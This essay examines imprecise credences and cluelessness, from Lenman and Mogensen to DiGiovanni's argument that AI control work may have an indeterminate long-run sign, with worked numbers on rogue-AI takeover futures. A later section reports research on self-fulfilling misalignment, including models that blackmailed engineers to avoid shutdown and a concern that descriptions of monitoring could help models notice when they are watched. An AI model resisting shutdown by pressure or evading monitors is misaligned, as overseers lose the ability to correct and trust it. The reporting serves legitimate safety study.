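# Imprecise credences and cluelessness about the long-run effects of AI interventions

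## Imprecise credences and Mogensen's argument from them

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Many of the people who fund it or work in it are motivated by impartial altruism, the aim of making the world better while giving weight to everyone their choices affect, however distant in space or time. Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most when we compare actions. A donor or researcher who thinks this way has to ask whether work on AI safety makes the whole future better in expectation, not just whether it makes the AI systems of the next decade less dangerous.

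The value of an action "in expectation" is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An answer therefore needs probabilities for events centuries away. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that our evidence about such events is too poor to fix a single probability for each of them. If so, he argued, familiar judgements about which causes do the most good may no longer follow. Anthony DiGiovanni has since argued for a similar conclusion from unawareness, the fact that we have conceived of some possible outcomes only coarsely and of others not at all. Mogensen's argument grew out of an older problem about the consequences of ordinary acts.

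### Cluelessness, simple and complex

James Lenman raised that problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes its central story. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard raids a village and on a whim spares a pregnant woman called Angie. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Hitler's victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her. Ordinary acts can have large effects in the same way, because any act that changes who has a child with whom, or delays a conception by a few seconds, changes who exists in the next generation, and those people go on to change the one after.

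Lenman argued against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), sets out his argument. We can foresee only a tiny part of an act's actual consequences, so a consequentialist could not tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly. But we plainly can tell, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

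In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves rejected two quick solutions to the problem of cluelessness. The first is that an act's effects fade with time. They don't, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. The second is that the good and bad effects cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts the same amount with equal probability, the running total is a random walk, and its expected distance from zero after n effects grows in proportion to √n. Some cancelling is almost certain, but a total close to zero is very unlikely.

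Greaves's own answer relies on the difference between actual and expected value. If a man helps an old lady across the road, he may set off a chain of events that ends with a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but he may also do so by walking on. For each such chain that could follow from helping, an equally plausible one could follow from not helping, so he should have the same credence, or degree of belief, in each. These possibilities then add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two options, and helping has the higher expected value because it benefits the old lady. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

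The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which says to give equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and in its general form it contradicts itself. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a credence of 1/2, while dividing them into n colours gives it 1/n. Greaves replies that only some restricted form of the principle has to be true. She admits that nobody has yet stated the restriction, but thinks the principle clearly applies in the road-crossing case. Shiller instead disputes Lenman's claim about ramifying effects, arguing that if many events are genuinely chancy, the intervening generations reshuffle the possibilities, much as shuffling a deck makes it irrelevant which card lay on top. A routine act would then hardly change the probability of any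 large political or moral event.

Some choices lack the symmetry of the road-crossing case. Greaves describes a predicament, complex cluelessness, in which three things hold of a pair of actions A and B:

- we have some reasons to expect the unforeseeable consequences of A to be, as a systematic tendency, substantially better than those of B;
- we also have some reasons to expect the reverse;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

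Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Suppose that saving children's lives increases the population. There are serious arguments both that the world already has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetric, and no sensible principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal credence whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

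Greaves is less sure how much this should trouble anyone. Decisions about going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree course, having children or giving up caffeine meet the same conditions, and most people make them without feeling clueless. She suggests that either the unease about charity is excessive or the three conditions do not identify its source.

### Imprecise credences and the maximality rule

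According to orthodox Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, we should each assign a precise credence, a single number, to every proposition and then choose the action with the highest expected value. Greaves grants that this may in the end be the right response to complex cluelessness. Mogensen calls it naive, because someone who puts an exact probability on the claim that bednets will raise the population, and another on the claim that this would be good, claims to know more than the evidence shows.

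The alternative is to have imprecise credences, each of them a set or range of numbers. The philosopher James M. Joyce, quoted in Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, holds that ambiguous evidence requires us "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". The formal model replaces a single probability function with a set of them, called the person's representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this set to a committee whose members each have definite opinions and who collectively represent one person's beliefs. Mahtani, in *Imprecise probabilities*, calls the smallest and largest numbers that the set gives to a proposition the lower and upper envelope.

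With many probability functions an action has many expected values, and "choose the highest" no longer picks anything out. Mogensen turns to the maximality rule. Write R for the representor, v(o) for the value of an outcome o, and p for one of the functions in R. The expected value of an action A on that function is

EV_p(A) = Σ p(o | A) · v(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The rule for preferring A to B, in symbols A ≻ B, is

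A ≻ B if and only if EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p in R.

A person is indifferent between A and B if they have the same expected value on every probability function. An action is permissible as long as no alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function.

Suppose that X is worth 5 more than Y if some hypothesis is true and 3 less if it is false, and that the evidence allows any probability q from 0.25 to 0.75 for the hypothesis. The expected value of X minus that of Y is 5q − 3(1 − q) = 8q − 3. X is therefore better by 3 at q = 0.75 and worse by 1 at q = 0.25, so the rule yields no preference. Adding a bonus of 0.5 to X doesn't change this, whereas any bonus would break a tie. The table compares X with an option Z that has the same expected value as Y at every q.

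| Option compared with Y | Advantage at q = 0.25 | Advantage at q = 0.75 | Verdict under maximality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | −1 | +3 | incomparable |
| X with 0.5 added | −0.5 | +3.5 | incomparable |
| Z | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| Z with 0.5 added | +0.5 | +0.5 | preferred to Y |

X and Y are incomparable. Neither is better, and they are not equally good. If Y is doing nothing, X has an indeterminate sign, meaning that it is better than doing nothing on some admissible estimates and worse on others. This differs from having an expected value of zero in how large a bonus is needed to settle the choice. With a precise credence of q = 0.375, X's advantage is exactly zero, so any bonus is enough. With the imprecise credence, the bonus has to be bigger than 1.

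Averaging over the range of credence functions requires weights, and a person with good grounds for one particular set of weights would have good grounds for a single precise function instead of a range.

Greaves doubts that "both options are permissible" can fully account for complex cluelessness, because of how it feels to face it. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves because it cannot choose between two options that it knows to be equally good. Most people would just pick one and think no more about it, but choices under complex cluelessness seem harder to stop thinking about.

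### The Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish

Mogensen tests these ideas on a choice that looks easy. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes insecticide-treated bednets for about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of around $7,500. Effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good with the resources they have, rank the bednets far above the wishes. Mogensen argues that an impartial altruist need not share that preference, from four premises:

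1. On any reasonable probability function, long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations.
2. Our evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that it warrants a representor with many functions in it.
3. The representor is wide enough to include a function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
4. The maximality rule governs the choice.

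Mogensen concludes that the two donations are incomparable, not that anyone should prefer Make-A-Wish. *The Philosophical Quarterly* published the paper, Mogensen (2020), *Maximal Cluelessness*, online in 2020 and in its 2021 volume. The argument in the published abstract rests on the same two supports as the working paper: the inscrutable indirect effects of our actions and the maximality rule.

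The case for the importance of the long run rests largely on how much would be lost if humans went extinct. Mogensen cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom, which assumes that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. On a conservative projection of the future population, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, or one life for every 10⁻¹⁶ of probability. A donation that saves one child but raises the probability of extinction by more than 10⁻¹⁶ would then do more harm than good in expectation, and no study could detect or rule out an effect that small. On bolder projections, in which people settle other stars and some minds run on computers, Bostrom values a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ at 10²⁰ lives, even after giving those projections only a one per cent credence. Shiller's reply to Lenman does not answer these calculations,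 because Shiller treats a shift of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of a genocide as too small to matter.

The evidence on the effects of bednets conflicts at nearly every step. When fewer children die, one expects the population to grow, and falling mortality is arguably the main cause of population growth since the seventeenth century. But parents who expect their children to survive also have fewer of them, and the Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now makes the population smaller. Many studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies use such different methods, from cross-country comparisons to quasi-experiments, that it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from them together.

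Even if we knew the effect on population, we would still have to decide whether more people would be good. A larger population would put more strain on resources and wildlife, but long-run historical trends suggest it would also produce more inventions, and some philosophers hold that additional lives worth living are good in themselves. Less malaria may speed up economic growth, though economists disagree about that too. Foreign funding for nets may have political effects on public health services that the usual methods cannot measure. Mogensen supposes that changes to the environment and to the pace of invention would slightly change the probability of extinction, and nobody can say in which direction.

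Given all this, Mogensen thinks it plausible that a rational person's representor includes some function on which giving to Make-A-Wish has higher expected value than giving to bednets. It might be one on which nets increase the population and thereby make extinction very slightly more likely. Under the maximality rule, one such function is enough to block the preference for bednets, so the argument depends on whether it belongs in the representor.

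Real donors have more than two options, and adding an option can change which of the others are permissible. If we set the value of Y at 0, the numbers in the table give X a value between −1 and 3, depending on the function. Suppose we add an option W that is worth 1 on every function. W beats Y on every function, so Y is no longer permissible, but X still is. A charity with better-understood effects could rule out Make-A-Wish in this way without ruling out the bednets. Mogensen allows for this possibility, but conjectures that the other charities GiveWell recommended would compare no better with Make-A-Wish than the bednets do, because we do not know how they affect the risk of extinction either.

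### Mogensen's concessions

Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the representor to be as wide as his argument needs. Nobody has a workable theory of how wide a representor should be for given evidence. Roger White formulated one candidate, on which your credence should spread over every chance that the evidence leaves open, but Joyce found a counterexample. You draw a coin at random from an urn that contains, for every coin with a chance x of landing grey side up, another with a chance of 1 − x. The chance for your coin could be almost anything, yet by symmetry your credence in grey should be exactly 1/2. People also cannot always tell what their own evidence is, so even a correct theory might not let them work out which functions belong in the set. Mogensen's premise therefore rests "in large part on an appeal to intuition", which he finds forceful and common enough to put the burden of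 proof on those who deny it.

Someone who lacks the intuition gets few other reasons to accept the argument. Buhler (2025) criticizes Mogensen's paper from the other side, arguing in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* that it understates how uncertain we are because it leaves out matters about which we are especially clueless.

Mogensen also does not claim that the maximality rule is correct. It has known problems, such as how it handles a pair of bets that Elga devised. But he thinks no rival is better all things considered, so we cannot rule maximality out and ought to avoid conclusions inconsistent with it. This means we should not be confident that bednets are the better choice. By the same reasoning, though, we should not be confident that the two charities are incomparable unless we can rule out the view that credences should be precise. The argument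 better supports the more guarded conclusion in the working paper's abstract, that no compelling decision theory takes both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty seriously and still delivers the usual effective altruist rankings.

Mogensen is in fact inclined to believe that those rankings are all true. He remarks that, as a philosopher, he believes many things despite sceptical arguments he cannot answer, and that this may be another such case. He does not expect people who already doubted the rankings to agree.

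### What the paper says about AI

A longtermist might take the malaria case as a reason to fund projects that aim directly at the far future. In a short passage on this response, Mogensen mentions AI once, giving the example of trying to reduce the risk of extinction by spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or artificial intelligence. He objects that we have no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims, and no prospect of getting any. The idea of deliberately steering civilisation is hardly older than the Enlightenment, and the results would unfold over periods too long for anyone to observe. We therefore have to rely on intuitive conjecture, which has a poor record in the fields where people can check it. He calls for further study, but thinks that in the meantime we should be sceptical that far-future projects will turn out to be rationally obligatory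 for an impartial altruist who has imprecise credences and follows the maximality rule.

This claim is modest. Work that is not obligatory may still be permissible, and the passage does not imply that AI safety work does harm or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Mogensen describes particular ways in which bednets might make the long-run future worse, but his only complaint about far-future projects is that evidence of success is missing. Under the maximality rule, if every function in the representor gave AI safety work even a tiny advantage over doing nothing, an impartial altruist would have to prefer it to doing nothing, however weak the evidence behind those functions. For the sign to be indeterminate, the work must make the future worse on at least one reasonable function, and this requires some account of how AI safety work could do that.

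## Estimating the long-run effect of an AI safety programme

In a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that began in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that work meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could also make the long-run future worse, and that nobody can say whether the harm would outweigh the benefit. He starts from unawareness, that is, from effects that we can describe only vaguely or have never thought of, whereas Mogensen started from conflicting evidence about effects that researchers have identified, such as population growth.

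### Unawareness and ordinary uncertainty

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want. "Misaligned AI takes over" is a coarse description of an outcome, because it covers both a world in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans one per cent of the reachable universe.

Ordinary uncertainty is easier to handle than cluelessness. Suppose that action B saves two more lives than A in world X, that A saves one more life than B in world Y, and that Y is three times as likely as X. A has the higher expected value, because three times one is more than two. We can work this out without knowing which world is real, but we do need to know how good each action's outcome is in each world. For an impartial altruist, that depends on the welfare of everyone who ever lives there, and a description such as "misaligned AI takes over" isn't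 detailed enough to determine it.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who both defend longtermism, see no fundamental difference between uncertainty and unawareness, because in both cases we lack information about the outcomes but can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, answers that we can specify what we are trading off under uncertainty but not under unawareness. Anyone can attach a best guess to a coarse description. The dispute is over whether that guess has better support than other guesses that would reverse the ranking.

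### The argument in three premises

The same post sets out the whole argument in three premises, which use the term "c-prefers". A person c-prefers A to B if they prefer A because of an impartial altruistic comparison of the two actions' possible consequences.

- **Normative premise.** To justify c-preferring A to B, it is not enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb. We have to expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences of both actions, would give A the higher expected value.
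- **Conceptual premise.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting the idealised self to put A above B, below B or level with it. A and B are then incomparable, and we should not force a ranking with a precise expected value or an informal best guess.
- **Empirical premise.** Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

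It follows that nobody is justified in c-preferring any action to any other. This conclusion covers far more than Mogensen's two charities, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of reasons, such as those of honesty or compassion.

Our understanding is "coarse enough" when the verdict depends on how we fill in the missing details and we have no good reason to fill them in one way rather than another. DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about the normative premise and about the part of the conceptual premise that rules out best guesses. He expects new criticism to be most productive on these two points.

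After the forum held a competition in the summer of 2026 for essays against the argument, DiGiovanni corrected several misreadings. Some entrants had pointed to good impartial reasons for giving to effective charities, as if he denied that there were any. His claim is that there are reasons on both sides and we don't know how to weigh them. Others thought he was worried about consequences we have no information about, and replied that a bare possibility should not affect a decision. He answered that the problem is ambiguous information. We have positive grounds to think that the possibilities we haven't examined include weighty considerations both for and against an action, and it is unclear which are weightier. Ignoring everything we haven't thought of would not help much, because the possibilities we have thought of are still too coarse.

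### From coarse hypotheses to a comparison

In an earlier post, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni turns this into a procedure for comparing two strategies:

1. List the hypotheses about the future that you are aware of, and add a catch-all, the hypothesis that covers every possibility not otherwise listed.
2. Divide each hypothesis into more specific scenarios. These are still only rough stand-ins for complete possible worlds.
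3. Give each scenario a precise value. Then, instead of choosing one probability distribution over the scenarios, use a set of them. If "misaligned AI takes over" divides into the paperclip scenario and the one per cent scenario, one distribution might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2 and 0.8.
4. Calculate each strategy's expected value on every distribution in the set, and apply the maximality rule: one strategy is better only if it comes out ahead on all of them.

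If the paperclip scenario is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, the coarse hypothesis has an expected value of 0.2 on the first distribution and 0.8 on the second.

The verdict then depends on which distributions go into the set. In *AMA* (2026), a public question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, one participant asked whether the set should contain every distribution that the evidence fails to rule out, or only those that we have some positive reason to take seriously. The first standard admits many distributions. In Joyce's urn, it might admit credences in grey other than 1/2, even though the symmetry of the coins fixes the credence at 1/2. DiGiovanni, who accepted neither standard exactly, advised setting credences as a precise Bayesian would, and including all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary. This gives the right answer for the urn, but two people who disagree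 about what seems arbitrary will have different sets, and may reach different verdicts on the same programme.

### Four futures

The worked example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals conflict with ours. DiGiovanni supposes that the programme's long-run effect comes almost entirely from its influence on lock-in, an event after which some feature of the long-run future, such as whose values govern it, is very hard to change. The example has four possible futures. In three of them, a civilisation from Earth locks in a set of values and then spreads into space. The values are those of rogue AIs that have disempowered humanity, of relatively benevolent humans, or of relatively malevolent humans. The fourth future, "other", covers all remaining possibilities.

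The programme changes how likely each future is, but not how good it would be. Its net effect is therefore

ΔEV = Δp(R)·v(R) + Δp(B)·v(B) + Δp(M)·v(M) + Δp(O)·v(O),

where Δp is the change in a future's probability, v is its value, and the letters stand for rogue, benevolent, malevolent and other. The four probabilities must still add up to one, so Δp(M) is minus the sum of the other three changes. These are the ranges that DiGiovanni allows:

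| Future | Change in probability | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | minus the sum of the other three | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He then picks three pairs of estimates from within the ranges. In each pair, a modest change in the inputs reverses the sign. The numbers in each cell follow the order R, B, M, O.

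| Case | Changes in probability | Values | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.020, +0.010, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 2.0, −0.2, 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| 2 | −0.020, +0.010, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0.0 | −0.0122 |
| 3 | −0.005, +0.010, +0.005, −0.010 | 0.0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4 | +0.005, +0.010, +0.005, −0.020 | 0.0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.0020, +0.0020, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
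| 6 | −0.0020, +0.0004, 0, +0.0016 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the value of the benevolent future. Multiplied out, they are

case 1: (−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = −0.0140 + 0.0200 − 0.0002 = +0.0058

case 2: (−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 0.2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = −0.0140 + 0.0020 − 0.0002 = −0.0122.

With the other inputs fixed, the net effect is 0.010·v(B) − 0.0142, which is negative whenever the benevolent future is worth less than 1.42.

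In both cases the programme does what its funders wanted and makes a takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely. But only half of that probability goes to the benevolent future, and nearly all the rest goes to "other", which is worth 0 in both cases. The benevolent future therefore has to be worth about twice as much as the rogue one for the programme to break even. The result also depends on valuing the rogue future at 0.7. If it were worth 0, the break-even point would fall to 0.02, far below the range for v(B), so the sign would not flip.

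Many people who work on AI safety would reject 0.7 without further thought. DiGiovanni argues for allowing it because human values vary widely and some are frightening. Humans and AIs might also differ in how much they reflect before lock-in, how they approach philosophy, or how well they cooperate, and it is not obvious that humans would do better in each of these respects.

The first pair concerns whether the target outcome is better than what it replaces. DiGiovanni, who credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, calls this outcome robustness. The other two pairs concern implementation robustness, which is whether the work moves the world towards its target without worse side effects. In case 4 the programme makes a rogue takeover more likely, perhaps because AI companies that adopt control measures become complacent about misalignment. The added probability comes from "other", which is worth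 0.5 here, and this turns a small gain into a loss. The programme reduces the risk of a rogue takeover by the same amount in cases 5 and 6, but in case 6 most of that probability goes to "other" instead of the benevolent future. This might happen if the work affected an arms race that led to a war with new weapons of mass destruction. A convincing argument that humans would run the future better than rogue AIs would not affect the last two pairs.

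DiGiovanni says that all these numbers are "pulled out of thin air", so the example illustrates how a sign can be indeterminate without establishing whether the sign of AI control is. Input ranges that include both help and harm are likely to produce results of both signs. The example also allows any combination of inputs, so a high value for the rogue future can go with a low one for the benevolent future. If, say, careful reflection tends to lead humans and AIs to similar values, some of those combinations would be implausible and the range of results would shrink.

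Greaves and MacAskill think narrower ranges can be justified. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable representor contains even one probability function on which mitigating AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they badly underestimate how such work could backfire.

### Grounds for wide ranges

One of his reasons concerns how we come to think of hypotheses. Suppose campaigners for the welfare of digital minds learn of a new danger, that public sympathy for AIs could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. They should presumably become more pessimistic about this particular effect, but it is unclear whether, and by how much, they should also become more pessimistic about the catch-all, the effects nobody has thought of yet. To work this out, a Bayesian would need to know how likely people were to come up with this hypothesis given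 each possible content of the catch-all, and nobody has a good way of estimating that.

The hypotheses we have are also not a random sample. People who want to act may more readily think of reasons why acting would help, while risk-averse people may notice the dangers first. Personal interests, chance conversations and the views of a movement's founders all affect which ideas get attention. If AI safety work looks good on the considerations found so far, it may be good, or the people looking may have been more likely to find considerations in its favour. DiGiovanni claims only that we can't tell the size or direction of this bias, not that it favours intervening.

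Dividing the future into exhaustive categories, for instance by whether alignment succeeds and whether one AI system or many become powerful, requires many estimates because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, each needing a probability and a value. Even a detailed category may be too vague to show whether an intervention does more good than harm. Suppose we know that it is hard to tell whether an AI is sentient, that most people want tight control over AIs but would not if they saw them as persons, and that misaligned AIs cooperate more with people who treat them well. We still wouldn't know whether a campaign for digital minds would prevent enough cruelty to outweigh the harm from weakening control.

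### Past reversals

His other main reason is that people trying to improve the world on a large scale have repeatedly found considerations that made a seemingly good intervention look bad. DiGiovanni's most relevant example is the early effort to warn people about advanced AI. It presumably seemed likely to help, but it may have encouraged people to found AI companies and added to the excitement about the technology. If more people want to build powerful AI than want to make it safe, drawing attention to it could do more harm than good. Another example is that persuading people to eat less beef can increase animal suffering if they eat a larger number of smaller animals instead. If people keep finding reversals like these, there are probably more that they haven't found yet.

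A participant in the *AMA* objected that the AI example shows ordinary error rather than unawareness, because people knew that drawing attention to a hazard could be dangerous but misjudged the size of the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this danger by 2011, and the participant recalled hearing in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, did net harm for this reason. The participant added that effective altruists today seem mostly to discuss more precise versions of the considerations they discussed in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people knew of the risk only in general terms, and arguably gave it too little weight because they could not picture the specific ways it would come about.

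That may be right about the history, but it weakens the induction. Almost any underestimated risk could count as coarse awareness by this standard, including risks that forecasters handle well enough by widening their margins of error. DiGiovanni also conceded that sharp reversals, from confidence in one sign to confidence in the other, are hard to find among longtermist causes. He attributed this to longtermists seldom being confident to begin with. The AI example also remains a conjecture about cause and effect, since nobody knows which companies would exist today without the warnings.

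### Experiments on text about misaligned AI

Researchers can test one way in which AI safety work might backfire. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include a lot of writing about AIs that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from this writing how AIs are expected to behave and then behave that way, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

The idea drew wide attention in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, revisited an earlier finding at the AI company Anthropic that models from across the industry, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took actions such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now attributes this behaviour in its Opus 4 model mainly to internet text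 that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The Next Web (2026) listed mostly science fiction and fan fiction as the sources of the behaviour, but also included earnest think-pieces about misalignment.

In a controlled test for *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One version got ordinary web text, and another got text with most writing about AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, about one per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave all four versions 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents dealt with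 situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would carry over.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios matched by documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

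Ordinary writing about AI made these models worse. But the filter removed science fiction and general discussion along with safety research, so the 14-point gap between the first two rows does not measure how much harm the warnings did. Adding more text about misaligned AIs had a small effect on the matched scenarios and none on the others.

Companies train models further before releasing them. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training in following instructions and declining harmful requests. Afterwards, the version that had read the extra documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. The order of training seems to matter, though, because some versions that got the documents only near the end stayed worse. The test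 is limited because the models were small, the team trained each version only once, and picking one of two written answers is very different from acting in the world.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about misaligned AIs, another on the same number about aligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. On the original team's scenarios, their scores fell in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In conversation tests, both copies trained on the documents scored at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, all three had about the same average score. On one benchmark,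 the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs, and OpenAI had no good explanation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose AI 2027 scenario is a widely read story about misaligned AI, expects this kind of text to matter less over time because it thinks later training will take up a growing share of the computing power that goes into a model. However, the group knows of no formal argument that a larger share of computing power means a larger influence on values.

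AI control research raises a narrower worry. Tice and colleagues note that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help later models work out when someone is watching. Their experiment did not test this, but further experiments could. The results might narrow the range for Δp(R) a little, though turning a score on a set of scenarios into a change in the probability of a rogue takeover would still take a lot of guesswork. The other routes to harm in the example, complacent companies and arms races, are much harder to study in a laboratory.

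## Arguments that the estimate can be narrowed to a positive sign

Several philosophers agree that an impartial altruist should compare actions by their expected consequences, and think AI safety work is still better than doing nothing. Some argue that all reasonable estimates of its value are positive. Others argue that we may act on our best guess even if other guesses would give a different answer.

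### Greaves and MacAskill's estimate

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety work with bednets, which they take to save 0.025 lives per $100. They admit there is no hard evidence on how much good AI safety spending does, so they choose numbers they consider cautious. Surveyed experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, but Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% for the coming century. They also suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes. The spending would then reduce the absolute risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. If the future will contain 10²⁴ beings in expectation, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives, or 100 lives on their most restrictive population estimate of 10¹⁴.

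To get below the bednets, they have to combine that restrictive population with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe and a 0.001% reduction in that risk per $1 billion. This gives

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁴ lives per $1 billion, or 0.001 lives per $100.

They think this combination is unreasonable as a precise estimate, but are less sure of their claim that no reasonable representor includes a result this low.

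They treat unawareness like ordinary uncertainty, and they also reply that a catch-all can stand for the possibilities we have left out. They add that our failure to think of the best option is no objection to our assessment of the options we have thought of. A later version of the paper, in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad), keeps this general approach.

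The figure of 0.001 lives tells us little about the sign. All three inputs are positive, so making them smaller shrinks the benefit without ever turning it into a harm. To allow for backfire, let s be the probability that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and b the probability that it adds 1%. On the largest population estimate, the expected effect of $100 is then

(s − b) × 10¹² lives.

Elsewhere in the paper, Greaves and MacAskill call it "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is as likely to be counterproductive as to succeed. But under the maximality rule, s has to be greater than b on every function in the representor. If b exceeds s by one percentage point on even one function, the expected effect of $100 on that function is as bad as losing ten billion lives, because the enormous size of the future increases the possible harms as well as the benefits.

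DiGiovanni's charge that Greaves and MacAskill underestimate backfire is therefore a claim about s and b. The expert surveys don't settle it, because they concern the danger from AI and not the effect of spending money to reduce that danger. Greaves and MacAskill also don't explain how to value the outcomes in the catch-all, which DiGiovanni thinks nobody can do without an arbitrary choice.

### Fragile credences and the forecasting record

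Gregory Lewis (2021), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends precise credences without claiming that they are well supported. A credence is fragile if more evidence or thought would probably change it a lot, and resilient otherwise. Most people's credence that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, but their credence that population growth speeds up technological progress is fragile. Lewis thinks that we should act on a fragile credence if we have to act now, but that its fragility is often a reason to investigate first. A donor to the Against Malaria Foundation might learn more about the total value of the gift by studying the effects of population growth than by refining the estimate of child deaths averted.

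Lewis also thinks representors discard information. Someone may consider both 0.05 and 0.7 possible as the probability of rain tomorrow but still find one of them more reasonable. The maximality rule ignores this, so one implausible function can block a comparison on which all the others agree. Representors can also make it impossible to learn. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, your credence in heads might cover every value between 0 and 1. The range then stays the same however many times you toss the coin, because for any value in it, some function in the set started with a prior strong enough to give that value after updating on the tosses.

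These are serious problems for the formal model, but they don't determine what the missing weights should be. Lewis accepts that our impressions of which functions are more plausible are imprecise, but proposes to combine them into a single distribution anyway. If equally defensible ways of combining them lead to opposite verdicts on AI safety, DiGiovanni's complaint about arbitrariness applies to the choice among those ways.

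Lewis's main evidence that best guesses are worth having comes from forecasting. In December 2017 the forecasting site Good Judgement Open asked whether another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about politics in most of the 27 countries but answered 10%. No country did, which gave Lewis a Brier score of 0.02. This score adds up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. On the questions Lewis answered, Lewis averaged about 0.23 and the median forecaster about 0.32. Someone whose representor included a credence above one half in such a referendum could not have said that an even-odds bet against it was worth taking, and would have missed a bet that was easy to win.

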